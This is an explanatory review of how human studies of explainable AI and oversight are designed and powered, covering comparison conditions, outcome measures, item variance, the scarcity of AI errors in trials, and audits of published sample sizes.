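# Statistical power and proxy tasks in human studies of AI explanation and oversight

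## What does a study measure when it asks whether explanations help?

Many people now make decisions after seeing an AI system's answer, which they can follow or ignore. For example, a radiologist sees a model's reading of a scan, or a loan officer sees a predicted chance of default. Researchers call this AI decision support. Explainable AI is the field that adds information about why the system produced its answer. Researchers hope that people who can see the reasons will know when to follow the system and when to overrule it.

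Many experiments have tested whether explanations help. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the design of more than 100 papers on people deciding with AI and found little agreement on tasks, on the help people received or on how to measure success. Two experiments on whether explanations help can therefore differ in all three.

### What counts as an explanation

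Feature attribution, the most common form of explanation in medicine, lists the inputs that drove an answer and gives each a number. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) presents Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen. For one patient, it put the odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes at 2.4 times normal. The display broke that figure down: high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, shallow breaths by 1.4, a normal pulse by 0.75 and everything else by 1.2. These numbers come from Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among the members of a team. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input's value is added, taken over the possible combinations of other inputs already included. The shares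 add up on a logarithmic scale, so the factors multiply to 2.4.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the answer. For example, the bank would have approved this loan if the applicant had earned $10,000 more. An explanation by similar examples might show a predicted house price beside comparable homes and their actual prices. A written rationale is a few sentences of argument. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) generated rationales for a set of visual puzzles by asking the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for its best answer and three or four lines of logic.

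None of these is guaranteed to describe what the model really computed. A confidence score ("80% sure") is a different kind of help, since it shows how certain the system is but not why, though many experiments test confidence scores and explanations side by side.

### What oversight adds

Ordinary decision support aims to improve decisions on average. In oversight, the person must also notice when the system has gone wrong and stop the error from taking effect. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) explains why this might call for explanations. People don't need explanations from a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because the problem is well understood and mistakes do little harm. For more complex tasks, designers cannot list every situation in which a system might fail or specify everything they want from it. An explanation at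 least gives a person some reasoning to check.

The overseer also needs the authority to act on a doubt. Fraud analysts at an online merchant, for example, can approve a payment, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well people oversee a system, because if the system is right 95% of the time, a person who accepts everything scores 95% and catches none of its errors. The same problem arises in scalable oversight, where people must judge systems more capable than themselves, for instance by listening to two AI systems debate.

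### Four quantities, and what follows from comparing them

An experiment on explanations can measure performance in four conditions. The accuracies below are invented.

| Condition | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 65 |
| AI alone | 80 |
| Person with the AI's answer | 76 |
| Person with the AI's answer and an explanation | 77 |

A researcher who compares the last row with the first finds a gain of 12 points and can report that explainable AI improves human decisions. Another who compares the last row with the third finds a gain of one point and reports that explanations add almost nothing. Both calculations are correct, but only the second comparison isolates the added effect of the explanation, because the other 11 points came from seeing the AI's answer.

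Comparing the last row with AI alone gives a third result, a loss of three points. If only accuracy matters, the organisation would do better to let the AI decide. This comparison is part of the test for what *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls synergy, where a person and an AI together outperform either one separately. The test is demanding, and it can also mislead about whether explanations help. If the explanation had raised people's accuracy from 66 to 77, the team would still have scored below the AI's 80, and a study without the third row would have recorded a failure.

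Cohen and colleagues measured all four quantities in one experiment. They gave 100 university students ten hard visual puzzles each, chosen so that the AI got six right. Students working alone got 24.6% right. Students with some form of AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%, more than double that score, while the AI by itself got 60%. Written rationales and heatmaps brought no significant gain over showing only the AI's answer.

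The same team got a different result with verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right; those who also saw a rationale written by a language model got 72.5%, which was better than the AI's own 60%. The gap is large, but each group had only 20 students, and the paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and error-catching, so one set was probably copied by mistake. A factory experiment, *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), also made the right comparison and found that people's median error rate was five times lower with explainable AI than with an unexplained system. Explanations can clearly help, but across studies of classification tasks, Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, judged them "not the decisive driver" of the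 improvement that comes with AI support.

### The missing condition in the hypoxaemia study

The test of Prescience, published in its final form in 2018, shows what happens when one of the four rows is missing. Lundberg and colleagues developed the system on records of some 53,000 operations at two hospitals. They then replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists, who rated the risk of hypoxaemia in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor saw Prescience's risk figure and explanation for about half the cases, and only the patient's data for the rest.

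The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case that ended in hypoxaemia got a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Condition | AUC before surgery | AUC during surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetist alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Anaesthetist with the risk figure | not tested | not tested |
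| Anaesthetist with the risk figure and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The doctors clearly ranked risks better with the risk figure and its explanation than without them. But the study can't show how much of the gain came from the explanation, because it didn't test doctors with the figure alone. If the figure alone would have brought them to 0.70 before surgery, the explanation added 0.06. If it would have brought them to 0.80, the explanation lowered their score by 0.04. A doctor who copied Prescience's figure would have scored 0.83, so the figure could easily account for the whole gain. Lundberg and colleagues noticed that when doctors moved away from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, make the lack of a figure-only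 comparison their main criticism of the study.

The argument for explaining Prescience's predictions was largely that explanations could guide treatment. A doctor who learns that shallow breathing is driving the risk, for example, can adjust the ventilator. But the experiment asked only for risk ratings and involved no treatment, so it could not detect the benefit its designers had most reason to expect. Their well-known projection, that anaesthetists who now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events could anticipate 30%, extends results from five doctors and recorded cases to all American surgery, and they said that trials in live operations were still needed. Eight years after the final publication, Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, report that prediction models of this general kind remain largely unused at the bedside.

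### Outcomes that go by the name of "help"

Researchers who have chosen the right comparison must still decide what to measure. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorted 97 user studies by what they measured. It lists 31 under trust and only 20 under the performance of people working with AI. The others measured understanding or usability.

A study that measures only accuracy treats all errors as equal. Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with three professional fraud analysts and measured how much revenue the merchant lost to wrong decisions. Showing the analysts a model's fraud score raised their accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, but lost revenue fell only from 9.5% to 8.9% of the possible total. The fall was small because the score mostly reduced false alarms, and missed fraud cost the merchant most.

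Accuracy can also hide over-reliance, the acceptance of AI answers that are wrong. Suppose the decisions in the earlier invented example are yes-or-no, and the AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. People who see only its answer might get 72 of the 80 right and catch 4 of the 20 errors, for a total of 76 correct. With explanations they might get 75 right and catch 2, for a total of 77. Accuracy has gone up a point, but the number of errors caught has halved. That is a bad result for oversight, yet it would look like a small success in a study that reported only the averages.

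The LSAT experiment moved both figures in the right direction. With written rationales, students' agreement with correct AI answers rose from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of AI errors that they put right rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. That still left more than half of the errors standing. (In a multiple-choice task, rejecting a wrong answer and correcting it are separate achievements, because a student can reject the AI's mistake and then make a different one.)

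Speed matters wherever people handle many cases. The fraud analysts took 79 seconds per transaction with the raw data and 51 seconds with the model's score. Adding explanations raised the time to between 58 and 67 seconds, depending on the method, with no measurable gain in decision quality. The analysts went through the conditions in that order, so practice may explain some of the early speed-up, but it is unlikely to explain the later slowdown.

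They also felt more confident with explanations. So did students in another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, in which 27 people answered each puzzle three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale hardly changed with the answer (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanations made these students more confident but no more accurate, so measuring confidence alone would have suggested that explanations helped.

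Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system. Lai and colleagues point out that the two can differ, since a tired or hurried person may follow a system that they do not much trust. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

The last common outcome is how well people can predict the model's answers. In a forward simulation test, people see an input and an explanation and must say what the model will answer, whether or not that answer is correct. This is a reasonable test of understanding, but a person could pass it and still be no use as an overseer. Someone who has learned that a loan model always rejects the self-employed can predict that it will reject the next self-employed applicant without asking whether that applicant would have repaid. People's own ratings of how well they understand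 a model are even weaker evidence. Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to raise these ratings, while results on objective tests are mixed.

### How close the test comes to the real decision

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by how close they are to actual use. Application-grounded evaluation tests people who do the job on the real task or a shortened version of it. A diagnostic aid, for example, would be tested with doctors making diagnoses. This gives the most direct evidence and costs the most. Human-grounded evaluation keeps human participants but simplifies the task, often so that laypeople can do it. Participants might choose the better of two explanations or do the forward simulation test. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no participants. Researchers score the method on a formal property that they use as a proxy for explanation quality, such as a small number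 of features.

Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functional measures were suitable once human experiments had validated the type of model, and simplified tasks were suitable for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. They did not settle which simplified tasks keep the essence of the real one, and that remains the central worry about proxy tasks.

The fraud study is application-grounded, and the student puzzles are human-grounded. The hypoxaemia study is also application-grounded, since practising anaesthetists judged real patients' records, although they only rated risk. But it lacked the comparison that the student experiment had, and its realistic setting doesn't make up for that. The student experiment had a complete set of conditions, but its results may not hold for anaesthetists.

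### Reading the numbers

The invented example can illustrate the statistical terms used in published results. Suppose that each human condition had its own group of 25 people, and that the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how much individuals differ, was 10 points. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within 10 points of their group's average.

The standard error describes how much the average would vary if the researchers repeated the study with 25 new people each time. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group size, so here it is 10/√25 = 2 points. The uncertainty in the difference between two groups depends on the uncertainty in both averages, so the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

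A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of studies. The interval for the one-point added effect of explanation runs from −4.7 to +6.7, so the data are compatible with explanations doing modest harm or a fair amount of good. The interval for the 12-point advantage over people working alone runs from 6.3 to 17.7.

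The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. It is about 0.72 for the one-point effect and about 0.0001 for the 12-point effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that explanations are useless, and it does not measure the size of an effect. With 2,500 people in each group, the same one-point difference would have a p-value of about 0.0004 but would matter just as little in practice.

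The standardised effect size, written d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Here d is 0.1 for the explanation and 1.2 for the whole package. A variant called g corrects for small samples by shrinking d, in this case by under 2%. Standardising lets researchers compare a study scored in percentages with one scored in dollars.

All these figures depend on what the researchers treat as varying. Lundberg and colleagues reported p-values below 0.0001 for the improvement with Prescience. They calculated these by repeatedly resampling the tested moments of surgery while keeping the same five anaesthetists. The p-values are therefore good evidence that these five doctors would also have done better with Prescience on other cases, but they do not account for the possibility that other doctors might respond quite differently.

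## How many people and how many decisions does such a study need?

The invented experiment had 25 people in each group, too few to distinguish a one-point benefit of explanations from no benefit. Researchers work out how many people are enough by choosing the power they want, which is the probability of a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. The calculation is short, but it is hard to say in advance how large an effect to look for.

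### The calculation for two groups

Suppose one group of n people sees the AI's answers, another group of n sees the same answers with explanations, and each person gets one score. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. The standardised effect d is that difference divided by σ, so its standard error is √(2/n).

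To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. (The test is two-sided, so it allows for explanations doing harm as well as good.) This 1.96 is "z for alpha". A true effect of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, because estimates scatter evenly around the truth. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true effect must lie another 0.84 standard errors out, and this is "z for power". Together they make 2.8 standard errors, the figure that Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give for 80% power. Setting d equal to 2.8√(2/n) and solving for n gives:

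n per group = 2(z for alpha + z for power)² / d²

The formula includes a factor of 2 because both groups' averages are uncertain. Because the effect size d is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, describe a 5% significance level and 80% power as the usual settings, but these are only conventions. For 90% power, the z value for power rises to 1.28 and the study needs about a third more people.

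| True effect (d) | People per group for 80% power | Power with 100 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 393 | 29% |
| 0.09 | about 1,940 | 10% |

By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is "medium" and 0.2 is "small". *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) reports a pooled added effect of explanation of 0.09. If the standard deviation of people's scores is 10 percentage points, that is less than one percentage point of accuracy.

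The formula can be rearranged to give the minimum detectable effect for a study of fixed size, which is 2.8√(2/n) at 80% power with n people per group. With 100 people per group, it is about 0.4, more than four times the pooled figure.

Many teams have planned for a medium effect. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) aimed for 300 people in groups of 50 on that basis. A comparison of two such groups has a minimum detectable effect of 0.56 and about 7% power to detect an effect of 0.09. In 2020 the researchers had no meta-analysis suggesting that the effect might be so small. The label "medium" can also mislead, because its value depends on the measure. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) arrived at 286 participants by assuming a "medium" d of 0.25. But 0.25 is the medium value of Cohen's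 f, which for two equal groups corresponds to a d of 0.5. Confusing the two measures changes the required sample by a factor of four.

A study needs far fewer people if everyone works under both conditions, because each person's general ability cancels out of the comparison. If scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 197 people in total instead of 786. The drawback is carry-over, since someone who has learned from the explanations how the AI goes wrong will still know it when the explanations are removed. The comparison will then understate the explanations' value.

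### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

With 100 people per group, the standard error of d is 0.14, so an estimate must exceed about 0.28 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.09, every significant estimate is at least three times the true size. Averaging the estimates from many small studies would give about the right answer, but not if journals and readers pay attention only to the significant ones.

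Gelman and Carlin use two quantities to measure how far significant estimates can mislead. The exaggeration ratio, or error of magnitude, is the average absolute size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point the wrong way. With 100 people per group and a true effect of 0.09, the exaggeration ratio is about 3.8, and about 5% of significant results would show explanations to be harmful when they actually help slightly. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio falls to 1.12 and sign errors almost never occur.

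A reader can make the same calculation for a published result. Gelman and Carlin give the example of a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a p-value of 0.035. That p-value corresponds to 2.1 standard errors, so the standard error was about 8.1 points. Polls from the same campaign suggested that even 2 points would be a generous estimate of the true difference. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6% power. Statistically significant estimates from such a study would be nearly ten times too large on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

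With 20 students per group, as in the LSAT experiment, only estimates above about 0.62 standard deviations reach significance. The estimated 24-point gain from written rationales is therefore probably somewhat high, though the true gain may still be large.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two quantities help neither with designing studies nor with interpreting them, and that testing against a minimum effect is better than testing against zero. The exaggeration ratio does depend on a guess about the true effect, so a sceptic who guesses low enough can make any finding look inflated. This objection doesn't apply to the 0.28 threshold, which follows from the group size alone.

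There is a related dispute over which effect to plan for. Gelman and Carlin want a realistic effect based on outside evidence, and warn that the smallest effect worth having may be larger than the true one. But a hospital that would pay for explanations only if they improved decisions by 0.2 has good reason to plan for 0.2, even if it suspects that the truth is 0.09. It needs to know whether the benefit is large enough to buy. (A separate calculation, for an equivalence test, gives the sample needed to show that it is not.)

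Both sides of this dispute would reject a plan based on the effect seen in a small pilot. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested *OpenHEXAI*, their free software for running explanation studies, on two tasks, judging the credit risk of German bank customers and predicting whether released prisoners would reoffend. Each task had six conditions with about 30 people in each. They calculated from the observed accuracies that a future study would need 154 people for the credit task and 22,395 for the reoffending task, and concluded that the second task was much noisier.

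Their own results don't support that. The standard error of each average was about 2 points on both tasks. On the reoffending task the six averages also had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is the scatter that chance alone would produce if the conditions made no difference. There was no effect there to plan for. (Nor does 22,395 follow from the published figures. For differences of that size, the usual calculation for six groups gives a few hundred people.)

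### Twenty decisions from one person are not twenty people

Most of these experiments ask each participant to make many decisions, so a paper may report thousands of observations from a few hundred people. How much the extra decisions help depends on three kinds of variation. People differ in ability, the same person gets some items right and others wrong for reasons specific to that occasion, and an explanation may help a great deal on one item but mislead on another.

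Suppose that each group has n people, that everyone judges the same m items, and that each person sees only one condition. The variance of the difference between the groups, which is the square of its standard error, is then:

2σ²(person)/n + 2σ²(residual)/(nm) + τ²/m

Here σ(person) is the standard deviation of ability across people, σ(residual) is the leftover variation in single decisions, and τ is the standard deviation of the explanation's effect across items. The formula is rearranged from one in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017). It has no term for each item's overall difficulty because both groups face the same items.

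Adding people shrinks the first term, adding items shrinks the third, and adding either shrinks the middle one. In the table below, σ(person) is 8 percentage points, σ(residual) is 40 and τ is 10. These values are invented, but 40 is realistic for decisions that are either right or wrong.

| People per group | Items | Person term | Residual term | Item term | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
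|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 5.00 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 5.00 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5.00 | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.28 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

Recruiting a hundred times as many people barely improves the study, because the 20 items alone leave a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.2 points. Using 80 items instead of 20 improves it far more. Judd and colleagues point out that when the number of items is fixed and small, adding people raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be well below 100%. Their rule of thumb is to enlarge whichever sample is smaller. With 300 people and 10 items, adding ten items will usually raise power much more than adding ten people.

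Suppose a researcher treats the 2,000 decisions in each group of the first row as independent. The calculated standard error would be about 1.3 points, less than half the correct 2.8. If explanations had no effect on average, the researcher would find a significant effect about one time in three, instead of one time in twenty. Comparing each person's average score is better because it accounts for differences between people. But it still leaves out the item term, so the false positive rate is about 24%. If τ were 5 points instead of 10, this rate would be about 10%.

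The item term belongs in the calculation when a study's conclusions extend beyond the items it tested. Few papers limit their conclusions to those items. For example, a conclusion that explanations help people detect fraudulent emails applies to emails the participants never saw. The term can be left out when only the tested items matter, as when a company wants to know whether explanations help with the 20 questions on a fixed certification test. In that case, variation between the questions is not a source of uncertainty.

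A study can cover more items without giving each participant more work. Ma and colleagues drew 200 cases for each task and gave each person a random 20 of them. With the invented values above, doing this with 100 people per group would reduce the standard error from 2.8 to about 1.9 points with the same number of decisions.

The number of decisions per person also changes the standardised effect, d. A person's score on five decisions is largely luck, so scores vary widely, and a true gain of 2 percentage points gives a d of 0.10. With 80 decisions each, luck mostly averages out, and the same gain gives a d of 0.22. The same d can therefore stand for quite different gains in accuracy across the studies behind a pooled figure such as 0.09. Stating the effect in percentage points, or in whatever unit the job uses, is safer for planning.

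### The scarcity of AI errors

Only trials where the AI is wrong can provide evidence about over-reliance. A study with 100 people per group and 20 decisions per person collects 2,000 decisions per group, but if the AI is right 95% of the time, only about 100 of them provide that evidence.

If people accept 70% of the AI's errors and explanations would reduce this to 60%, detecting the change with 80% power takes about 350 error trials in each group, even if all the trials are independent. If each person makes 20 decisions and the AI is wrong on one in twenty, each person sees one error, so the study needs about 350 people per group. With 100 people per group, the smallest change it could detect with the same power is nearly 20 points. If everyone judges the same 20 items, the study contains only one AI error, and adding participants cannot show whether explanations help people catch errors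 in general.

Researchers usually respond by showing participants more errors than the AI would normally make. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied a type of model that detects named features, such as time pressure in an email, and bases its answer on them. Their email classifier was right on 92.3% of test emails, but each participant judged ten emails of which the model had classified eight correctly and two wrongly, an accuracy of 80%. This is a sensible compromise, though people who keep meeting errors may grow warier than they would be at work. Bogani and colleagues gave no feedback on answers, which should have limited that effect.

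Even so, the evidence about errors was weak. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, and those who also saw the detected features were right 68% of the time (adjusted p = 0.047). Each group made fewer than 200 such decisions, all from a pool of six misclassified emails. The analysis accounted for some emails being harder than others, but not for the features helping more on some emails than on others, which amounts to setting τ to zero. If τ were 10 points, the standard error of the 13-point difference would rise from roughly 5 points to 6.5, and the difference would no longer be significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. In a second experiment, which used photographs of sparrows and had a pool of four misclassified images, Bogani and colleagues found no significant difference on the model's errors.

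The definition of over-reliance also affects how large a study must be. Ma and colleagues count wrong AI answers that people adopted as a share of all decisions, including those on which the AI was right. By that measure, an AI that is right 95% of the time can never produce more than 5% over-reliance. On their credit task, the AI was right 67.5% of the time, and people who saw its answer without an explanation had an over-reliance score of 23.4%. They therefore went along with about 72% of the AI's errors (23.4/32.5). But people who never saw the AI's answers made the same mistakes about 59% of the time, because the hard cases were hard for everyone. Seeing the AI's answer added only about 13 percentage points, and a study of whether explanations reduce the AI's influence has to detect some fraction of that.

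### Interactions need far more people

Many of the most interesting hypotheses are about interactions, in which the size of an effect depends on another variable. For example, explanations might help novices more than experts, or help when the AI is wrong but not when it is right. Testing such a claim means estimating two effects and subtracting one from the other.

A study might have four groups of n people: novices and experts, with and without explanations. The estimated effect of explanations has a variance of 2σ²/n among novices and the same among experts, so the difference between the two effects (the interaction) has a variance of 4σ²/n. The average effect compares all 2n people who saw explanations with all 2n who didn't, so its variance is only σ²/n. The standard error of the interaction is therefore twice that of the average effect, and detecting an interaction of the same size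 takes four times as many people.

Interactions take more people to detect than average effects of the same size, and they are often smaller. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 takes 786 people in all. Showing that the effect is 0.2 larger among novices than among experts takes about 3,140, and showing a difference of 0.1 takes about 12,560.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) gives a worked example from a neighbouring field. In a pretest, responses to AI and human outreach differed by 0.35 scale points when the message was informational and by 0.75 when it was persuasive. The average difference is 0.55 and the interaction is 0.40, so detecting the interaction takes about seven and a half times as many people as detecting the average difference. The researchers planned for 1,800 participants, 450 in each of four groups. In their simulation, this sample gave 100% power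 for the average effects and 90% for the interaction.

A power calculation for an interaction can also make a study seem better powered for simpler comparisons than it is. Bogani and colleagues planned for 340 participants, which gave 82% power to detect what they call a small three-way interaction between the type of support, the true category of the item and whether the model was right. That test uses all four conditions and all ten items. Testing whether showing the features helps people catch the model's errors uses only two conditions, with 85 people in each and two decisions per person. The minimum detectable difference for that comparison is about 15 points, before any adjustment for multiple comparisons.

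### Finding power by simulation

The formulas above assume tidy designs. Real studies often have yes-or-no outcomes, people who see different items and several conditions. It is then easier to invent data many times over and count how often the planned analysis finds the effect. For a two-group study of accuracy, the steps are:

1. Fix the design: the number of people per group, the pool of items, how many items each person sees and how many of those the AI gets wrong.
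2. Choose a baseline accuracy and the smallest gain worth detecting, and convert both to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A baseline of 76% is 1.15, and a rise to 81% adds 0.30.
3. For each person, draw an ability from a bell curve with mean zero. A standard deviation of 0.44 corresponds to about 8 percentage points.
4. For each item, draw a general easiness, with a standard deviation of perhaps 0.7, and a separate number for how far the explanation's effect on that item departs from the average. A standard deviation of 0.55 for the second number corresponds to a τ of about 10 points.
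5. For every decision, add up the baseline, the person's ability and the item's easiness. If the person sees explanations, also add the average gain and that item's departure from it. Convert the total back to a probability and draw a right or wrong answer with that probability.
6. Run the exact analysis planned for the real data, and record the estimate and whether it was significant.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at least 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the power, and the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true gain is the exaggeration ratio.
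8. Set the average gain to zero, keep everything else and run it all again. About 5% of the results should now be significant. If many more are, the analysis is treating related decisions as independent.

With 100 people per group, the variance formula gives power of roughly 40% for this five-point gain if everyone judges the same 20 items, and roughly 80% if everyone judges the same 80. A simulation that gives very different answers probably contains a mistake. A team interested in over-reliance should also record the result separately in step 6 for the items the AI gets wrong, because power for overall accuracy is a poor guide to power for detecting over-reliance.

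A pilot is a good way to estimate the standard deviations in steps 3 and 4. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes a study of when people change their minds after AI advice. The researchers fitted a model to a pilot with 57 people, then replaced the estimated effects with target values before simulating studies of 100 to 500 people. They chose 300, which gave more than 80% power. Using targets avoids planning around an effect the pilot overestimated by chance, but the required sample size still depends on the targets. The target for the AI's expressed confidence was 0.8. On the log-odds scale that such models normally use, that would raise a 30% chance of changing one's mind to 49%. An effect half that size would require roughly four times as many people for the same power.

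## How large have published studies been, and did they justify their size?

Few teams that tested explanations on people before mid-2022 reported any planning of this kind. The best evidence is an audit of 220 user studies of explainable AI by the philosophers Peters and Carman.

### The audit

A July 2022 search of three databases returned 2,523 hits. Removing 535 duplicates and reading the titles and abstracts of the rest left 206 papers, and following citations added 14 more. The search went back to 2012, but 215 of the 220 papers date from 2018 or later.

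Both researchers then coded every paper separately, and their coding was reasonably reliable. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, was between 0.71 and 0.90, where 0 means coders agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. For the hardest judgement, how broadly a paper states its conclusions, two outsiders recoded a quarter of the papers and agreed with the researchers at 0.66 and 0.74.

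The standard for justifying a sample size was lenient. A power analysis counted, but so did a rule of thumb, a precedent in earlier studies or a practical limit such as money. For interviews, researchers could also cite saturation, the point at which more participants would add nothing new. Even so, 194 of the 220 papers (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. None of the 27 qualitative studies gave a reason.

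Peters and Carman also found that 150 papers (68.2%) drew at least one conclusion about people or users in general. This figure deserves less weight because a single present-tense sentence could put a paper in that group. One of their examples is "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." They suggest writing that participants preferred item-centric explanations. That is a good habit, but it doesn't change the evidence, so the 68.2% partly measures how researchers write.

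Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples (p = 0.009). Peters and Carman compare the two groups only by average rank, but those ranks imply that a randomly chosen paper with a justification would have more participants than a randomly chosen paper without one about 66% of the time. All the qualitative studies, which tend to be small, are in the group without a justification. That alone would produce some of the difference, so the result doesn't show that having to justify a sample size makes researchers recruit more people.

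They found no significant evidence that quantitative papers with broad conclusions had larger samples (p = 0.061). But the same conversion gives 62%, nearly as large as the difference they had accepted as real, and the result became significant (p = 0.027) when they dropped papers without peer review. Treating it as a sign that breadth and sample size are unrelated is an odd slip in a paper about sample size. (The appendix has a plainer one. It lists 36 papers with a justification in the peer-reviewed subset, although the full set has only 26. Another line there implies 25.)

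### A missing reason is not the same as missing power

Peters and Carman checked whether studies gave a reason for their sample size, but did not calculate power. They counted a study with 2,000 participants and no stated reason the same as one with ten participants and no stated reason, so 88.2% is not the share of studies that were too small. They also excluded papers that had five or fewer participants or didn't report a number, which leaves out some of the worst cases.

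A study can also pass the audit's test and still have too few participants to detect the effect being tested. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which tested a chatbot that explains a model's advice, based its sample size on a "default" effect size, an f of 0.25. With four groups and a strict significance threshold of 0.0125, that required 244 people, or 61 per group. The minimum detectable effect between any two of those groups is about 0.6 standard deviations. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used the same f to arrive at 53 people in each of six groups, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.54 standard deviations.

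Effects that large are believable for some outcomes. *Explanation Navigator* measured how well people understood an explanation, and a good guide might improve their understanding a lot. Such large effects are much less likely for decision accuracy, where Haag's pooled added effect is 0.09.

### How many people took part

Peters and Carman recorded each study's sample size and put their data online, but their paper gives no median or range. Another survey, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), covers 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants. The mean was 95, and 81 studies had fewer than 100. The standard deviation was 126, so a few large studies raise the mean above the size of a typical study.

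Even if 100 people work under both conditions and their scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, the minimum detectable effect is 0.28, three times Haag's figure.

Samples in medicine are smaller. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports a mean of 34.5 users per study. Of the purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of those listed sample size as a limitation. Even if every participant works under both conditions, a study with 16 people can reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.7 or larger.

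Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that publishes many of these experiments, have similar habits. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 review by Caine, which found that studies at CHI, the field's main conference, had a median of 20 participants and a 75th percentile of 46. The 2026 team cite this, alongside a power analysis, to show that their own 100 participants exceed common practice. Peters and Carman would accept this precedent as a justification, but the sample sizes other teams usually choose don't indicate how large an effect is.

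The biggest studies are also too small to detect an effect of 0.09. Rong and colleagues mention between-subjects experiments with up to 1,070 people in three conditions and 1,250 in five. If the groups were equal in size, their minimum detectable effects were 0.21 and 0.25.

More participants would not have solved every problem with these samples. Peters and Carman (2024) analyzed 206 papers from the same search in a companion paper, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, and found that 99 did not report where their participants came from. Of the 82 that named a single country or region, 56 still drew a conclusion about people in general. A larger sample from the same country narrows the confidence interval but does not show whether the result holds elsewhere.

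### Has practice improved?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reported that 0.7% of papers on explainable AI included some form of human study. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers, but read only the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases about human testing. Of those, 128 included a human study.

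That figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" just before one of seven terms, such as "test", "trial" or "feedback". "Study" was not one of them, so the search would miss an abstract that mentions only a "user study". Peters and Carman, who searched for that phrase, had already found 220 such papers by mid-2022. Suh and colleagues rightly point out that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%.

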